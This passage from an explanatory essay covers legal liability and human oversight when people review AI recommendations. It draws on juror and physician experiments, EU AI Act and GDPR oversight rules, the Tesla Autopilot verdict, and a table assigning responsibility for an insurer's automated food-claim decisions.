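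This gives radiologists a reason to follow up a finding they doubt. Suppose a radiologist considers only the risk of losing a lawsuit and, without AI, would order another test whenever the chance of bleeding was at least 4%. If an AI alert makes her about a third more likely to lose a case over a missed bleed, she would order the test at 3%. Some patients would benefit, but more healthy patients would have unnecessary tests.

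Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew that the AI system made mistakes. When both the radiologist and the system had missed a patient's bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told how often the system's "normal" results were wrong. Hospitals that measure their AI system's error rate could therefore use the figures in court, as well as to decide when to trust the system.

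The order of work matters too. In a later experiment with the same invented case, 282 people read that the AI system had flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleeding. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan once, after the AI system had flagged it. Only 53% thought so if she had also read it before seeing the AI result. That is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

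Participants seem to give credit for a judgment that the radiologist made independently. But a second reading takes time, and the experiment did not test whether it helps radiologists find more bleeds. A hospital could adopt the second reading purely as legal protection. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI system misses the abnormality, and that the results may not predict the outcomes of real trials, where jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other.

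A doctor who follows AI advice may face less blame, even when the advice leads to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) presented participants with a case in which a dose of chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. In different versions, an AI system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

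When the AI system recommended a standard dose, the 1,202 US adults rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. The 248 German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. Their views matter because German courts usually rely on medical experts instead of juries. When the system recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it received similar ratings. The US results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario.

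Doctors who rejected a standard dose departed from both normal practice and the AI system's advice, so comparing them with doctors who accepted it cannot separate the two effects. Comparing doctors who gave the same nonstandard dose is more informative. US adults rated this decision 5.16 when the AI system had recommended the dose and 4.74 when the doctor had given it against the system's advice. German physicians also favoured the doctor who followed the advice, but German lay adults made no clear distinction.

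These differences are modest, and they come from opinions on a seven-point scale, not actual verdicts. But together with Bernstein's results, they suggest that a reviewer can often protect herself by agreeing with the AI system. An employer who wants her to use her own judgment has to protect her when she disagrees for a good reason and turns out to be wrong.

### What European law requires of human oversight

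Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether someone should get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. How far each duty goes depends on the risk and the circumstances. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

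Article 14 therefore covers much of what a reviewer needs to avoid becoming a crumple zone. It puts duties on the developer and the employer instead of just telling the reviewer to be careful. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part, since a chatbot's wrong suggestions misled even the trained doctors in the trial described earlier. The Act also sets no minimum detection rate, so an organisation could comply without knowing whether its overseers catch any errors.

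Article 14 also does not generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk uses, an organisation could in principle let an AI system decide some cases alone, as long as people can monitor it and step in.

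The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The listed uses include pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for spoiled food.

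Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene.

An employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator, which applies a national version of the law, has said the same about rubber-stamping. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" but identified three common elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, must understand how the system works, and must consider all the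 relevant information instead of depending on the recommendation.

Token review is hard to prove from records. If an AI system is rarely wrong, even a careful handler accepts nearly all of its recommendations, so a regulator can't tell from her acceptance rate whether she read the claims. The regulator would learn more from how long she spent, which documents she opened and whether she caught errors planted to test her.

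Green objects that the right to human intervention relies on people to complain after a decision has already harmed them, and many won't know how. A rule against solely automated decisions also encourages organisations to add a human reviewer even where review does little good. Such a rule puts case allocation at a disadvantage, because the cases the AI system settles alone count as solely automated, however accurate its decisions are.

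### A jury divides the fault

Courts can hold both the supervisor and the machine's maker responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

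McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame. Before the trial, the judge rejected the idea that McGee's admitted carelessness decided the matter, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

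Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to make sure that drivers paid attention. Only Tesla could have made these changes, but McGee could have prevented the crash by looking at the road. The jury's division of fault is therefore closer to a rule that responsibility falls on whoever could have prevented the crash than to a rule that the supervisor is always responsible.

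The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, supports the company. It argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argues that the extra technology would have created other risks, such as sudden braking for nonexistent hazards. The brief warns that makers may stop offering safety features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses one.

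That last argument has some force, since partial automation cannot work if its maker must prevent every kind of misuse. But Tesla decided where drivers could use Autopilot and how the car monitored their attention, so it seems Tesla should answer for at least some of the results.

The verdict would probably have helped McGee less if he had been the one injured. In most US states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have received nothing, according to Marquette University Law School. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves, so a supervisor can bear the whole loss even when a jury thinks the manufacturer was partly to blame.

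### When nobody answers for the machine's part

Subtask ownership spares people from answering for work they could not control, but it can leave nobody to answer for the machine's work, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Nyilasy and colleagues imagine a bank whose lending team has rejected qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer says she followed the procedure, the vendor says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance department cannot find a single action that caused the harm.

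A similar gap in responsibility could arise if an AI system refused food claims on its own. The handler who takes the customer's call might never have seen the claim. The developer might say the insurer chose the confidence threshold, and the manager who chose it might have left. The insurer would still be legally responsible, but the customer would need someone who could reopen the claim, and the insurer would need someone to notice if wrong refusals became more common.

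The insurer can close the gap by naming someone to answer for every claim the AI system settles. That person need not read each claim but must be able to change the threshold or switch the system off. The developer can accept some responsibility by contract, for example by promising a maximum error rate on certain types of claim and paying if the system exceeds it. This makes sense for faults that only the developer can find or repair, as with the Therac-25.

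Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations state who can override the AI system, when to escalate a case, whether its advice is binding and how to record it. For the insurer's food claims, a complete assignment might look like this:

| What to specify | Full supervision | Case allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A handler decides every claim | The AI system decides confident cases under A$500, and a handler decides the rest |
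| What the handler needs | The original documents, 4 minutes per claim and authority to refuse | The original documents, 10 minutes per claim and the reason for the handoff |
| Who answers for a wrong decision | The handler, if she had what she needed to prevent it, and otherwise the claims manager | The claims manager for automatic decisions, and the handler for her own on the same condition |
| Who can stop the AI system | The claims manager, or any handler who reports a serious fault | The claims manager, who must act if audited errors pass a set limit |
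| What the record contains | The recommendation, the documents opened and any changes | The AI system's estimate, the threshold and the software version |
| Who pays the customer | The insurer | The insurer, which may recover money from the developer |

Step allocation needs one more rule, because a correct decision can be based on a wrong fact. The handler answers for the amount she sets, and the claims manager answers for the file that the AI system assembles. If the file lists A$350 but the receipt shows A$250, the handler is at fault only if her job includes comparing them. The insurer has to decide whether it does before a mistake happens, or it will be tempted to decide afterwards that checking the receipt was always her job.
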